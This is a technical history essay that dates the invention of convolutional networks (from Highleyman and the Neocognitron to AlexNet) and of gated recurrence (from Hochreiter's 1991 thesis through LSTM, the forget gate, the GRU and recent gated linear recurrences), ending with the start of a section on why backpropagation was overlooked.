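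Each sum in this system covered the whole image, with no local filters. Each weight belonged to one fixed position on the grid and was not shared, so moving a digit sideways by one column would have matched its strokes with the wrong weights. In a second attempt, Highleyman and a colleague, Lou Kaminsky, built a scanner that broke digits into lines, cusps and closed loops. A six was a loop with a cusp above it. These features were local, but the engineers had chosen them by hand.

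Recht may have had a different document in mind. The *'Highleyman's AI' directory*, an online bibliography, lists the thesis, a 1959 patent and a 1961 paper on an analog method of character recognition. If any of them describes sliding one set of weights across an image, Highleyman would have an early claim to weight sharing. Showing that he had a layered network would take much more evidence. There is currently no good evidence that he invented convolutional networks.

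A less famous program from the early 1960s came closer. In *A Pattern Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators*, Uhr and Vossler described software that generated its own patterns of 5 by 5 cells, recorded where they matched in the image, and adjusted them with experience. A pattern that can match at any position is in effect a local filter with shared weights, and this program learned such filters. But it was not a layered neural network, and it did not use gradients to learn.

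### The Neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, in a group that studied how people see and hear. In 1975 he published the cognitron, a network that learned to recognize patterns but treated the same pattern in a new position as a different one. He solved this problem with the Neocognitron.

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) took the network's structure from a theory of the visual system by the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In their theory, simple cells respond to a feature such as an edge at one place, and complex cells respond to the same feature anywhere in a slightly larger area. Fukushima imitated this by alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". Each S-cell responded to a feature in a patch of 5 by 5 cells in every plane of the previous layer. The S-cells in a layer formed 24 planes, which would now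 be called feature maps. All the cells in a plane had the same input weights, and each cell applied them to patches centered on its own position.

The C-cells did the downsampling. A C-cell took its inputs from a small group of S-cells in one plane and responded strongly if at least one of them did. If the pattern moved slightly, a neighboring S-cell responded instead and the C-cell's output barely changed. The planes shrank from 16 by 16 cells in the first S-layer to 10 by 10, 8 by 8, 6 by 6 and 2 by 2, and finally to a single cell that covered the entire image.

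Based on Fukushima's figures, the Neocognitron had 29,400 adjustable excitatory weights, three times as many free parameters as the 1989 zip code network. It would have had about 1.13 million if each S-cell had its own weights. Fukushima thought he had to defend the assumption that weights were identical, because nobody knew whether real nervous systems kept their connections matched in this way.

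What the Neocognitron lacked was backpropagation. For each image, the program picked out the S-cells with the largest outputs, with at most one winner from each plane. It then strengthened the winner's connections:

Δa(v) = q c(v) u(v)

Here a(v) is the weight of the connection from position v in the patch, u(v) is the activity of the cell at that position, c(v) is a fixed factor that favors the center of the patch, and q sets the speed of learning. The program made the same change to every other cell in the winner's plane, so each plane came to specialize in a feature that often appeared in the images. The rule used no correct answers and measured no error, so it did not steer the early layers toward features that would help the last layer tell the patterns apart.

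Fukushima tested it on small problems. He showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, at random positions. By the end, each digit activated a single cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other digit. The network also recognized shifted, distorted and noisy versions of the five shapes. It learned to separate the letters X, Y, T and Z too, although they share strokes. He gave no error rate for these tests.

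Ten digits were much harder for the network to learn. In the 1980 paper, it could learn all ten only if Fukushima adjusted its settings properly and presented the patterns "skillfully", and small departures from either could ruin the result. He thought that 24 planes in each layer were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory for more. The Franklin Institute's profile, *Kunihiko Fukushima*, presents this experiment as a plain success in reading handwritten numbers from zero to nine.

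The date is fairly secure. Fukushima cited a preliminary report he gave at a conference in Tokyo in August 1979, and a Japanese journal article came out the same year. The English article, which most later authors cite, appeared in April 1980.

### Shared weights and backpropagation, 1986 to 1990

The longer of the two 1986 publications by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describes a network that had to tell a T from a C. Each letter consisted of five squares and could appear in any of four rotations, anywhere on a grid. Each hidden unit received input from a patch of 3 by 3 squares, and the researchers forced all the hidden units to have the same weights. Backpropagation found weights that solved the task. The network had local filters, weight sharing and training by backpropagation, but no downsampling layers.

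Later writers disagree about who deserves credit for weight sharing. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, cited Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams for the idea of forcing units at different places to have identical weights. Schmidhuber (2021), in his essay *2011*, credited Fukushima with the basic architecture but wrote that Alex Waibel added weight sharing and backpropagation in 1987. The Neocognitron paper contradicts both accounts, because identical weights are one of its central assumptions. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1986 network was, more narrowly, an early case of shared weights trained by backpropagation, which weakens Schmidhuber's case for treating Waibel as the first to combine the two.

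Waibel's network was the first of these to compete with an established method on real data. *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues, 1987) describes a network for distinguishing the spoken consonants B, D and G. The sound that identifies a consonant can come a little earlier or later in a recording, much as a digit can sit to the left or right in an image, so the network moved its filters along the time axis. Geoffrey Hinton was a co-author, which may explain how the idea of shared weights reached the project.

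The input was 150 milliseconds of speech, represented as 15 frames of 16 numbers, each number giving the strength of the sound in one frequency band. The first hidden layer had eight filters, each covering three frames with 48 weights. The second had three filters, one for each consonant, each covering five frames of the first layer's output. The network then summed the evidence for each consonant over the nine remaining time positions, which made the exact timing less important, but it had no downsampling between layers. It had only 504 different weights, not counting biases and the output units.

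Training was slow even at this size. The group used about 800 examples and ran through the set between 20,000 and 50,000 times on a supercomputer with four processors. To save time, they began with three examples, one of each consonant, and roughly doubled the number whenever the network had learned the current set.

They tested the network on 1,946 new examples from three speakers, with separate training for each speaker. It got 98.5 percent right, compared with 93.7 percent for the best of the group's hidden Markov models, a popular statistical method for recognizing speech. This comparison is more informative than anything in the Neocognitron paper because it uses a large test set and a serious alternative method. However, it covers only three consonants, and the same laboratory developed both systems.

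The report is dated October 30, 1987 and labeled "Internal Use Only". Waibel gave a public talk under the same title in Tokyo that December, and the journal version followed in March 1989. A footnote in the report mentions the Neocognitron as a solution to a similar problem in vision, so the group knew of Fukushima's work.

Wei Zhang and colleagues, also in Japan, returned to images. Histories usually date their network to a Japanese conference paper of 1988. The journal article, *Parallel distributed processing model with local space-invariant interconnections and its optical architecture* (Zhang and colleagues, 1990), describes a network of shared local connections trained with backpropagation, and reports that in simulations it could classify shifted and distorted patterns. The group chose this design partly because it suited optical hardware, which calculates with light. The abstract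 mentions no downsampling and gives no error rate. If the conference paper describes the same network, Zhang's group trained such a network on images a year before LeCun's, but two years after the network for T and C.

### Handwritten digits at Bell Labs, 1989 to 1998

Bell Labs returned to handwritten digits in the late 1980s, this time with mail from the US Postal Service. Denker, Gardner and colleagues described one system in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*. It combined neural networks with older techniques, and people chose the features in its first layers. LeCun joined the laboratory in 1988, and his group later used backpropagation to train the feature detectors as well.

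The data came from a sorting office in Buffalo, New York. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, the group used 7,291 of the 9,298 scans for training, which left about 2,000 for testing. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College put the zip code network's error rate on the test digits at about 5 percent, or roughly 100 mistakes. A mail sorter can pass doubtful cases to a person, so the group also measured how many digits the network would have to reject to reach a given accuracy. Rejecting 12 percent lowered the error rate on the rest to about 1 percent.

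The network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* reached the same 1 percent error rate while rejecting only about 9 percent of the digits. These results came from real mail, with little preparation of the images beyond separating the digits and scaling them to a standard size.

The 1989 zip code network has the strongest claim to be the first with all four parts. It used local filters with shared weights in two successive layers, moved them two positions at a time, and learned every weight by backpropagation. Counting the final sum over time in Waibel's time-delay network as downsampling would move the date back to 1987, but that sum removed all the remaining information about position in a single step. The zip code network, like the Neocognitron, reduced this information gradually. Its grid shrank from 16 by 16 to 8 by 8 to 4 by 4, so the second layer could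 still detect how the first layer's features were arranged.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, November 1998) presented LeNet-5, a larger network from the same research program, and compared many methods on a standard set of handwritten digits. After training on 60,000 digits, LeNet-5 misread about 1 percent of 10,000 test digits, this time without rejecting any. According to *Convolutional neural networks* (Law, 2025), AT&T used LeNet-5 to read bank checks, making it one of the first neural networks to succeed commercially. As an invention, it added little to the four parts. It is important because of the scale of the test and the amount of detail the group published.

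### DanNet and AlexNet

For more than a decade after LeNet-5, convolutional networks worked well on digits, but most people who worked on photographs were not yet convinced by them. Two networks that ran on graphics processors changed this, and both are candidates for the first usable recipe.

Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland built DanNet in 2011. A Microsoft team had used graphics processors for convolutional networks in 2006, but their networks were shallow and trained only about four times faster than on an ordinary processor. Schmidhuber reports a 60-fold speedup for DanNet.

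DanNet won four contests in 2011 and 2012, which involved recognizing Chinese handwriting, recognizing traffic signs, segmenting images and detecting cancer in microscope slides. In the traffic-sign contest, the winning entry, which combined the outputs of several networks, misclassified 0.56 percent of the images. Human test subjects averaged 1.16 percent, and the next-best program, from LeCun's team, misclassified 1.69 percent. DanNet's success on such different tasks is good evidence that the method was not limited to digits.

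Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The organizers released the results on September 30. AlexNet beat its nearest competitor by 9.8 percentage points, according to the software company Pinecone. It had about 60 million parameters, roughly 6,000 times as many as the zip code network.

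The argument for the design had hardly changed since 1989. In a passage that Ungar reproduces in university slides, Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task of recognizing objects, so the network needed built-in knowledge about images. Convolutional networks provided it, and they were easier to train than ordinary networks with layers of similar size because they had far fewer connections and parameters.

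AlexNet differed from the 1989 network in some details that helped training. Its units passed on positive sums unchanged and turned negative ones into zero. The derivative of such a unit is 1 when it is active, compared with at most 0.25 for the S-shaped unit in the 1986 experiments. Multiplying by 0.25 at each of five layers shrinks the gradient about a thousandfold. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one.

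Neither detail was entirely new. Fukushima had introduced the first in 1969 and used it for the Neocognitron's S-cells, and Schmidhuber regards dropout as a variant of a method that Stephen Hanson published in 1990. Another popular technique, downsampling by keeping the largest value in each group, dates from 1990 for speech and 1993 for images. Schmidhuber thinks the known techniques were sufficient by then and the only important task left was to speed them up. DanNet's victories without AlexNet's additions support his view, at least for those four contests. They don't show that a network could have won ImageNet by the same margin without those additions. Schmidhuber is also defending his own group's work.

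DanNet was clearly first, but a usable recipe also has to work for other people. Schmidhuber himself writes that DanNet's successes "required a precise understanding of the inner workings of GPUs", which few researchers had. AlexNet required it too, but Krizhevsky released his code, and other groups were soon building deeper networks for the same contest, such as VGG Net in 2014 and ResNet in 2015. So 2012 is a better date than 2011 for a usable recipe for photographs.

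The recipe for recognizing digits is much older. The 1989 description was complete enough for people to rebuild the network decades later, including one who reran it in 2022, though they had modern software. The 1998 paper gave far more detail and used a data set that anyone could obtain.

### The parts and the dates

| Work | Local filters | Shared weights | Downsampling | All layers trained by backpropagation |
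|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highleyman, about 1960 | No | No | No | No |
| Uhr and Vossler, early 1960s | Yes | In effect | No | No |
| Neocognitron, 1979–80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it had its own rule |
| Network for T and C, 1986 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time-delay network, 1987 | Yes, over time | Yes | Only a final sum | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1988 or 1990 | Yes | Yes | None mentioned | Yes |
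| Zip code network, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DanNet, 2011, and AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice between 1979 and 1989 depends on whether the training method is part of the invention. Law defines a convolutional network as one that uses convolution in at least one layer, however it learns, so the Neocognitron of 1979 qualifies. But 1989 is the better date for when people could first have built the networks that later succeeded, because those networks learned their filters by backpropagation.

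| Criterion | Best-supported date | Basis | Rival dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance, layout only | 1979 | Neocognitron | Early 1960s, if a program with movable 5 by 5 patterns counts |
| First appearance, all four parts | 1989 | Zip code network | 1986, if downsampling is optional; 1987, if a final sum over time counts as downsampling |
| Working demonstration | 1987 | Time-delay network, with 1,946 test examples and a strong rival | 1980, if five digits and no error rate are enough; 1989, for images |
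| Usable recipe | 1989 to 1998 for digits, 2012 for photographs | Published details that other groups could use | 2011 for photographs, if DanNet's contest wins are enough |

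## When was gated recurrence invented?

Gated recurrence developed in stages, most of them in one research group. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, explained why ordinary recurrent networks fail to learn from distant events. In 1995 he and his supervisor, Schmidhuber, described a memory cell with gates, called long short-term memory (LSTM). The forget gate, which now matters most, came about five years later, and in 2015 researchers found that many LSTM users did not know how to set it.

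### The gated cell

An LSTM cell stores a number, c, and updates it at every step t:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Here cₜ₋₁ is the value stored at the previous step. The forget gate, fₜ, sets how much of that value the cell keeps (a higher gate value means it keeps more). The candidate, gₜ, is the new content that could be added, a number between −1 and 1, and the input gate, iₜ, sets how much of it the cell adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. The network computes them from the current input and its previous output, using weights that training adjusts. An output gate, oₜ, controls what the rest of the network receives: hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ), where tanh is an S-shaped function from −1 to 1.

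Suppose a network reads a text one letter at a time and must track whether the current letter is inside a quotation. At the opening quotation mark, an input gate of 1 and a candidate of 0.8 put 0.8 into an empty cell. While the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell holds 0.8. At the closing mark, setting both gates to 0 clears the cell. If the forget gate were 0.5 inside the quotation, the cell would hold 0.4 after one letter and 0.2 after two.

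The error signal shrinks in the same way during learning. Along the direct path through the cell, the derivative of cₜ with respect to cₜ₋₁ is fₜ, so backpropagation multiplies the signal by the forget gate's value at each step back in time.

| Forget gate | Signal left after 20 steps | Signal left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About one millionth | Less than a trillionth |
| 0.73 | 0.2% | Less than a trillionth |
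| 0.88 | 8% | 0.0003% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The first three values are common starting points. Each gate applies the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. When training begins, the weights are small and random, so the gate's value depends mostly on the bias. A bias of 0 gives 0.5, a bias of 1 gives 0.73 and a bias of 2 gives 0.88.

### Multiplying signals before LSTM

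Schmidhuber writes that Ivakhnenko and Lapa's 1965 networks already contained "the now popular multiplicative gates". Ivakhnenko's method is known for units that compute a polynomial of two inputs, u and v, with a term proportional to their product. When u is near zero, this term passes on almost nothing of v, so u acts as a computed multiplier. But u could also be 5 or −5, which would enlarge v or reverse its sign.

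The larger problem is that these were feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. They stored no state from one step to the next, so nothing in them corresponded to fₜcₜ₋₁. Gated recurrence therefore does not date from 1965, though that may be a fair date for multiplying signals in a deep network.

Recurrent networks with multiplication existed before LSTM appeared in a journal. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) acknowledged that theirs was not the first and cited 1992 work by Watrous and Kuhn. Their network multiplied pairs of signals throughout, whereas LSTM used multiplication only to control access to a protected memory. Watrous and Kuhn had not designed it for long delays, and nothing in it kept the error signal from fading. Its computation at each step also grew with the square of the number of weights, while LSTM's grew in proportion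 to the number. For one of the 1997 networks, which had 10,504 weights, the square is about 110 million.

Also in 1992, Michael Mozer came close to gated recurrence by a different method. He gave each unit a time constant that set how quickly its state changed, much like a forget gate fixed at one value. According to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, these constants needed external tuning to handle long delays.

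### Hochreiter's analysis of 1991

Hochreiter's thesis, written in German, explained why recurrent networks trained by backpropagation learned short delays but not long ones. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's summary of the argument, each step back in time multiplies the error by a weight and by the derivative of the unit's function. For the S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, that derivative is at most 0.25. A weight of 2 therefore gives a factor of at most 0.5, and after 20 steps along that path, no more than a millionth of the error remains. If the factor were 2, 20 steps would enlarge the error about a million times and make learning unstable.

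Neither larger weights nor a larger step size fixes vanishing gradients. Very large weights push the units onto the flat parts of their activation function, where the derivative shrinks faster than the weight grows. A larger step size increases the effect of recent and distant errors by the same factor, so the recent ones still dominate.

The error stays constant only if the weight times the derivative equals 1. The simplest solution is a unit that outputs its input unchanged and feeds itself through a connection with a weight of 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later named this the "constant error carrousel". On its own it worked only for certain simple problems, because the same incoming weight had to let an important input into the memory and then keep later, irrelevant inputs out. Similarly, the same outgoing weight had to let other units use the stored value at some times and stop it from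 disturbing them at others.

The thesis therefore has a good claim to the diagnosis and the self-connection, but gates solved the conflicts that remained. In *Deep Learning*, a history of his group's work that he has updated several times, Schmidhuber (2019) says that the thesis led to the "basic principles" of LSTM, which is a weaker claim than saying it contained the gated cell. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also rediscovered the diagnosis, publishing a very similar analysis in English in 1994, and later papers often cite both works.

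### LSTM without a forget gate

The gated cell came out as a technical report in 1995 and, by Schmidhuber's account, failed its first peer review that year. The journal version followed in 1997. It had an input gate and an output gate but no forget gate, so its update was:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

This is the modern cell with f fixed at 1, as in the last row of the table above. Stored values did not decay, but the cell could not discard them, and the program had to reset every cell to zero after each sequence.

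Training used only part of the gradient. Errors flowed back through a cell's stored values for as long as necessary, but an error that left the cell through a gate or an input was used to update the weights there and went no further. This kept the computation small and prevented errors from exploding along other paths.

Before testing the cell, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that they could solve many published long-delay problems by guessing random weights until a network worked. Guessing was often faster than the methods the problems were meant to showcase, so they designed tasks for which it was impractical.

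In one task, a network had to predict each symbol in a sequence that began with x or y, continued with a fixed series of other symbols, and ended by repeating its first symbol. With a delay of four steps, an older training method for recurrent networks succeeded in up to 78 percent of trials. With ten steps it never succeeded, even after five million sequences. LSTM succeeded in every trial with a delay of 100 steps, after about 5,000 sequences on average. Schmidhuber's earlier method, which trained one network to compress the sequence for another, succeeded in a third of its trials. It always failed when random symbols filled the gap and left nothing to compress, while LSTM still succeeded every time. LSTM also solved the hardest version, which had a delay of at least 1,000 steps and hundreds of possible distracting symbols.

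These experiments are a convincing working demonstration of memory over long delays. The differences in performance are so large that the inventors' tuning could hardly explain them. But every task was artificial, and the input came as separate sequences with clear ends.

### Learning to forget, 1999 to 2005

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper already described how the contents of a purely additive cell drift if most of its inputs have the same sign. Adding 0.1 at each of 50 steps brings the cell to 5, where the derivative of tanh is about 0.0002, so the gradient still vanishes. They slowed the drift early in training by starting the input gate near zero.

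The drift gets worse if nothing resets the cell. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) used continual versions of benchmark problems that the original LSTM had handled better than its rivals. Every algorithm failed, including the original LSTM. Adding a forget gate let the cell learn when to reset itself, and LSTM then solved the problems easily. Schmidhuber dates this version to 1999–2000 and says everybody now uses it.

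In 2005 Graves and Schmidhuber changed the training method in *Framewise Phoneme Classification with Bidirectional LSTM and Other Neural Network Architectures*. They computed the full gradient, letting errors flow back through the gates as well as the cell. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, LSTM was faster and more accurate than ordinary recurrent networks. They also ran one network forward through the recording and another backward, so that each decision could use the sounds before and after it.

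Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) point out in *LSTM* that the full gradient let programmers check their code by comparing its gradient with a finite-difference estimate. With the truncated method, the two would disagree even in a correct program. This check made it much easier for people outside the group to write an LSTM that worked.

### The forget bias that people forgot

The paper that introduced the forget gate also recommended starting it with a positive bias, so that a new network would retain stored information until it had learned what to discard. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) reported that recent LSTM papers did not mention this advice and that many practitioners had never heard of it. Most practitioners started with small random weights, which initially set the forget gate to about 0.5.

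Jozefowicz and colleagues came across the problem while looking for a better design than the LSTM. Their program generated variations on known designs and tested about 10,000 of them, with some 230,000 combinations of settings. No design consistently beat the existing ones, but changing one starting value in the LSTM helped on most tasks.

| Network | Arithmetic, accuracy | Predicting XML code, accuracy | Predicting English text, perplexity |
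|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
| LSTM without a forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| LSTM, usual starting values | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM, forget bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. The figures in that column come from larger networks than the others.

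Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that the bias closed the gap between LSTM and the gated recurrent unit, a newer alternative. In their results, this was true for arithmetic, but for XML the bias closed only a little over half the gap. They also called the forget gate relatively unimportant for language, although removing it from their larger models raised perplexity from 81.4 to 100.8. The gate clearly mattered much more than its starting value in these tests.

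The tests were not a demanding check of the starting value, though, because training backpropagated through only 35 steps at a time. Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, tried longer delays. In one task, a network read a sequence of random numbers, two of them marked, and then had to give the sum of the marked pair. With 200 numbers and a forget bias of 1, none of five LSTMs learned the task within 5,000 weight updates, but all five did within 20,000, with a median of 8,100.

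They compared this with a method that Tallec and Ollivier proposed in 2018, which gives each cell its own timescale. A cell with a timescale of u steps starts with a forget bias of log u, so its gate starts at u/(1 + u). For a timescale of 100 steps, the gate starts at 0.99, and the cell keeps 37 percent of its contents over those 100 steps. All 360 networks that started this way learned their task within 5,000 updates, even with sequences of 400 numbers. When the researchers deliberately set the range of timescales about four times too short or too long, 119 of 120 networks still succeeded.

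These were small networks on artificial tasks, but the result matters for measuring lags. A network with a poor starting value could still learn the 200-number task, but it needed more training, and someone who stopped at 5,000 updates could have blamed either the method or the computer. Jozefowicz and colleagues warned that researchers might make the same mistake by concluding that an LSTM can't learn long delays when they had only started the gate badly.

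The importance of the forget gate was also discovered late. Greff and colleagues tested eight modified LSTMs on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 runs that took about 15 years of processor time. None was significantly better than the standard version, and the forget gate was one of its two most critical parts. Schmidhuber, whose group had invented the forget gate 15 years earlier, was a co-author. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) credits this study and one by Jozefowicz and colleagues with discovering the gate's importance, and asks whether anyone would have thought the other gates necessary if the first LSTM had had only a forget gate.

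### The gated recurrent unit

Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, in 2014. It has no separate memory cell, and its state h is also its output:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜnₜ

Here nₜ is the candidate and zₜ is the update gate. 1 − zₜ replaces the LSTM's forget gate, and zₜ replaces its input gate. A second gate, the reset gate, sets how much of the old state the network uses to compute the candidate.

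Greff and colleagues describe the GRU as a simplified LSTM with its input and forget gates tied together, which matches the equations. But tying the gates changes what the unit can do. An LSTM cell with both gates at 1 can count events without limit by adding 0.1 to its state for each one. A GRU replaces a fraction of its old state with the same fraction of a new candidate value, so its state is always a weighted average and can't go beyond the range of the candidates.

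There is some evidence that the GRU is a good design in its own right. The three best networks from the search by Jozefowicz and colleagues all resembled it. However, the search began with the LSTM and the GRU, and the researchers conceded that it had not found anything very different from them. Researchers also disagree about an early comparison, a 2014 study by Chung and colleagues. Greff and colleagues say that its results were mixed, whereas Jozefowicz and colleagues say that it found the GRU better.

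The GRU also inherited the starting-value problem. With a bias of 0, its update gate starts at 0.5, so it loses half its state at each step. Kholodniak and Prokhorov trained five GRUs from the usual starting values to recall one of eight symbols at the end of a 45-step sequence. None learned the task within 5,000 updates, though all five did within 20,000. "Simplification" describes the GRU better than "reinvention", because its new element is a constraint on an update that was already well known.

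### From time steps to layers

A very deep feedforward network has the same difficulty as a recurrent network over many time steps, because backpropagation multiplies the error at every layer. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber introduced highway networks, which apply the gated update to layers:

y = C(x)x + T(x)H(x)

The layer's input x takes the place of the old cell contents, and H(x), the result of an ordinary layer, takes the place of the candidate. C and T are gates. Schmidhuber says that a highway network was ten times deeper than earlier feedforward networks. The design is a clear case of transfer, since all three inventors had worked on LSTM and the update is almost identical to LSTM's. It still needed new experiments, because success with recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step, did not guarantee success with feedforward networks, where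 each layer has its own weights.

Residual networks followed in December 2015, from Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft. Each block of layers adds its result to its input:

y = x + H(x)

Schmidhuber (2025) gives a timeline of deep residual learning in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, and elsewhere he traces the idea to Hochreiter's thesis. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter essay that akmaier wrote with AI support, largely agrees. It treats the thesis, LSTM, highway networks and residual networks as stages of one idea, and notes that a highway layer becomes a residual layer when its gates are at 1. This is true of the general formula above, but not of the simpler version that Srivastava and colleagues used, in which C equals 1 − T, so the two gates can't both be 1.

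Residual networks resemble the self-connection of 1991, but they have no gates, so they are not a form of gated recurrence and at most share an ancestor with LSTM. Similar equations don't show how an idea reached its later users, and credit for residual networks is still disputed. For dating purposes, highway networks are a later application of the gated cell, and residual networks are a related method.

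### Gated recurrence in recent language models

After 2017 most language models switched from recurrent networks to the Transformer, which uses "attention" to compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. Attention is easy to run in parallel, but the model has to store information about every earlier word, and each new word takes longer as the text grows. A recurrent network instead keeps a state of fixed size, but an LSTM's gates depend on its previous output, so step 500 can't begin until step 499 is finished.

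A gated linear recurrence removes this dependence by computing the gates and the candidate from the current input alone. Write bₜ for iₜgₜ, the new content. Two successive updates then combine into one of the same form:

c₂ = f₂(f₁c₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (f₂f₁)c₀ + (f₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can combine all the neighboring pairs of steps at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For a sequence of 1,024 steps, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 consecutive updates.

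Two Chinese companies used such recurrences in large language models in 2025. In September Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters. Three quarters of its attention layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which replace the single stored number with a table of numbers, fade the table with a gate, and correct old entries as they write new ones. In October Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters and a similar mix of layers, but gives different parts of the table their own forget gates. Moonshot reported that it outperformed a model with ordinary attention that had the same training. For texts of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), it generated text up to six times faster and needed up to 75 percent less memory for earlier tokens. The memory saving is expected, because three quarters of the layers no longer store every token.

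The forget gate in these models is recognizably the one from 2000. The table of numbers is older. akmaier notes that a March 1991 report by Schmidhuber used the same basic computation as later "linear" versions of attention. But Gers and colleagues' gates depended on the previous output, and removing that dependence lets the new layers train efficiently on parallel hardware. These models are therefore a late success for the forget gate, but not for the LSTM as a whole. Both models also keep ordinary attention in a quarter of their layers, so gated recurrence accounts for only part of their results.

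### The dates for gated recurrence

| Criterion | Best-supported date | Basis | Rival dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appearance, self-connection that preserves the error | 1991 | Hochreiter's thesis | None earlier among the works discussed here |
| First appearance, gated memory cell | 1995 | LSTM technical report | 1992, if any multiplication in a recurrent network counts; 1997, if only a journal paper counts |
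| First appearance, cell with a forget gate | 2000 | Gers and colleagues | 1999, for the earlier version |
| Working demonstration | 1997 | Delays of 1,000 steps on artificial tasks | 2000, for streams without resets; 2005, for recorded speech |
| Usable recipe | 2005 | Forget gate and full gradient together | 2000, if the truncated gradient was good enough; 2015, for long delays |

Later practice supports the 2005 date, since Greff and colleagues identify Graves and Schmidhuber's version as the most common in the literature. LSTM took longer to succeed outside the laboratory. It won three handwriting contests in 2009, but the entries came from Schmidhuber's own group. According to Schmidhuber, Google used it to improve speech recognition on Android phones in 2015, and by 2017 Google and Facebook were both using it for translation. Gers and colleagues had published the right advice about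 the bias in 2000, but it was forgotten, and the case for dating the usable recipe to 2015 is that people could not use advice they had never come across.

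## Why were the methods overlooked and then found again?

The advice about the forget bias was in print for 15 years before many LSTM users heard of it. Backpropagation took longer to reach the people who needed it, for several reasons. Some researchers believed that a unit had to switch sharply on or off. Others had the method but used it for something else, or published it where neural network researchers would not look. A few knew what it was for, tried it and were disappointed.

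Most of the personal accounts come from interviews. Anderson and Rosenfeld (1998) published conversations with 17 researchers in *Talking nets*, and Liu quotes several of them at length in an online essay on the history of backpropagation.

### Widrow and the sharp threshold

In 1956 Bernard Widrow, who had just finished a doctorate at MIT, spent a week at the Dartmouth College workshop on artificial intelligence. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013), he recalled thinking that a brain-like machine would take about 25 years to build, and that no young academic could go that long without results. He looked for a smaller system that could learn, and by 1960 he had published a training rule for a single unit he called the Adaline.

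The Adaline added up its weighted inputs and produced +1 if the sum was above a threshold or −1 if it was below. In training, the error was the difference between the desired output and the sum itself, before the threshold was applied. This error changed smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent worked.

This doesn't work for a hidden unit, because nobody knows what its sum should be. The gradient has to pass through the unit's threshold, which blocks it as Rosenblatt's thresholds did. For example, raising a hidden unit's sum from 0.3 to 0.31 leaves its output at 1, whereas the S-shaped function used in 1986 would raise it from 0.574 to 0.577.

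Widrow's group later built networks of Adalines in which the second layer took a fixed majority vote. When the vote was wrong, the training rule adjusted the units that were voting the wrong way but were closest to switching. The rule could train the first layer only because the second never changed. Widrow said that the group would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

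*30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) reports that Widrow's laboratory turned to adaptive filters after failing to train networks with several layers. It worked on them for about 20 years. These filters became commercially important in high-speed modems and long-distance telephone lines, so Widrow had little reason to return to training multilayer networks.

Digital machines could also compute thresholds more easily than smooth functions. Widrow and two colleagues were still looking for a better way to train threshold networks in 1987, a year after the *Nature* paper, and devised a new rule. In 1988 David Andes, of the US Naval Weapons Center, replaced the thresholds in that rule with smooth functions. Widrow's group then recognized that the result was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation.

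Widrow overstated the case when he recalled that nobody in the 1960s knew about the need for smooth units. Liu found units with continuous outputs in Rosenblatt's 1962 book, and Amari proposed gradient descent for all layers in 1967, but very few people combined these ideas.

### Minsky and the all-or-nothing neuron

The threshold came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as "all-or-none" devices that could carry out logic, and many researchers still thought of neurons that way decades later.

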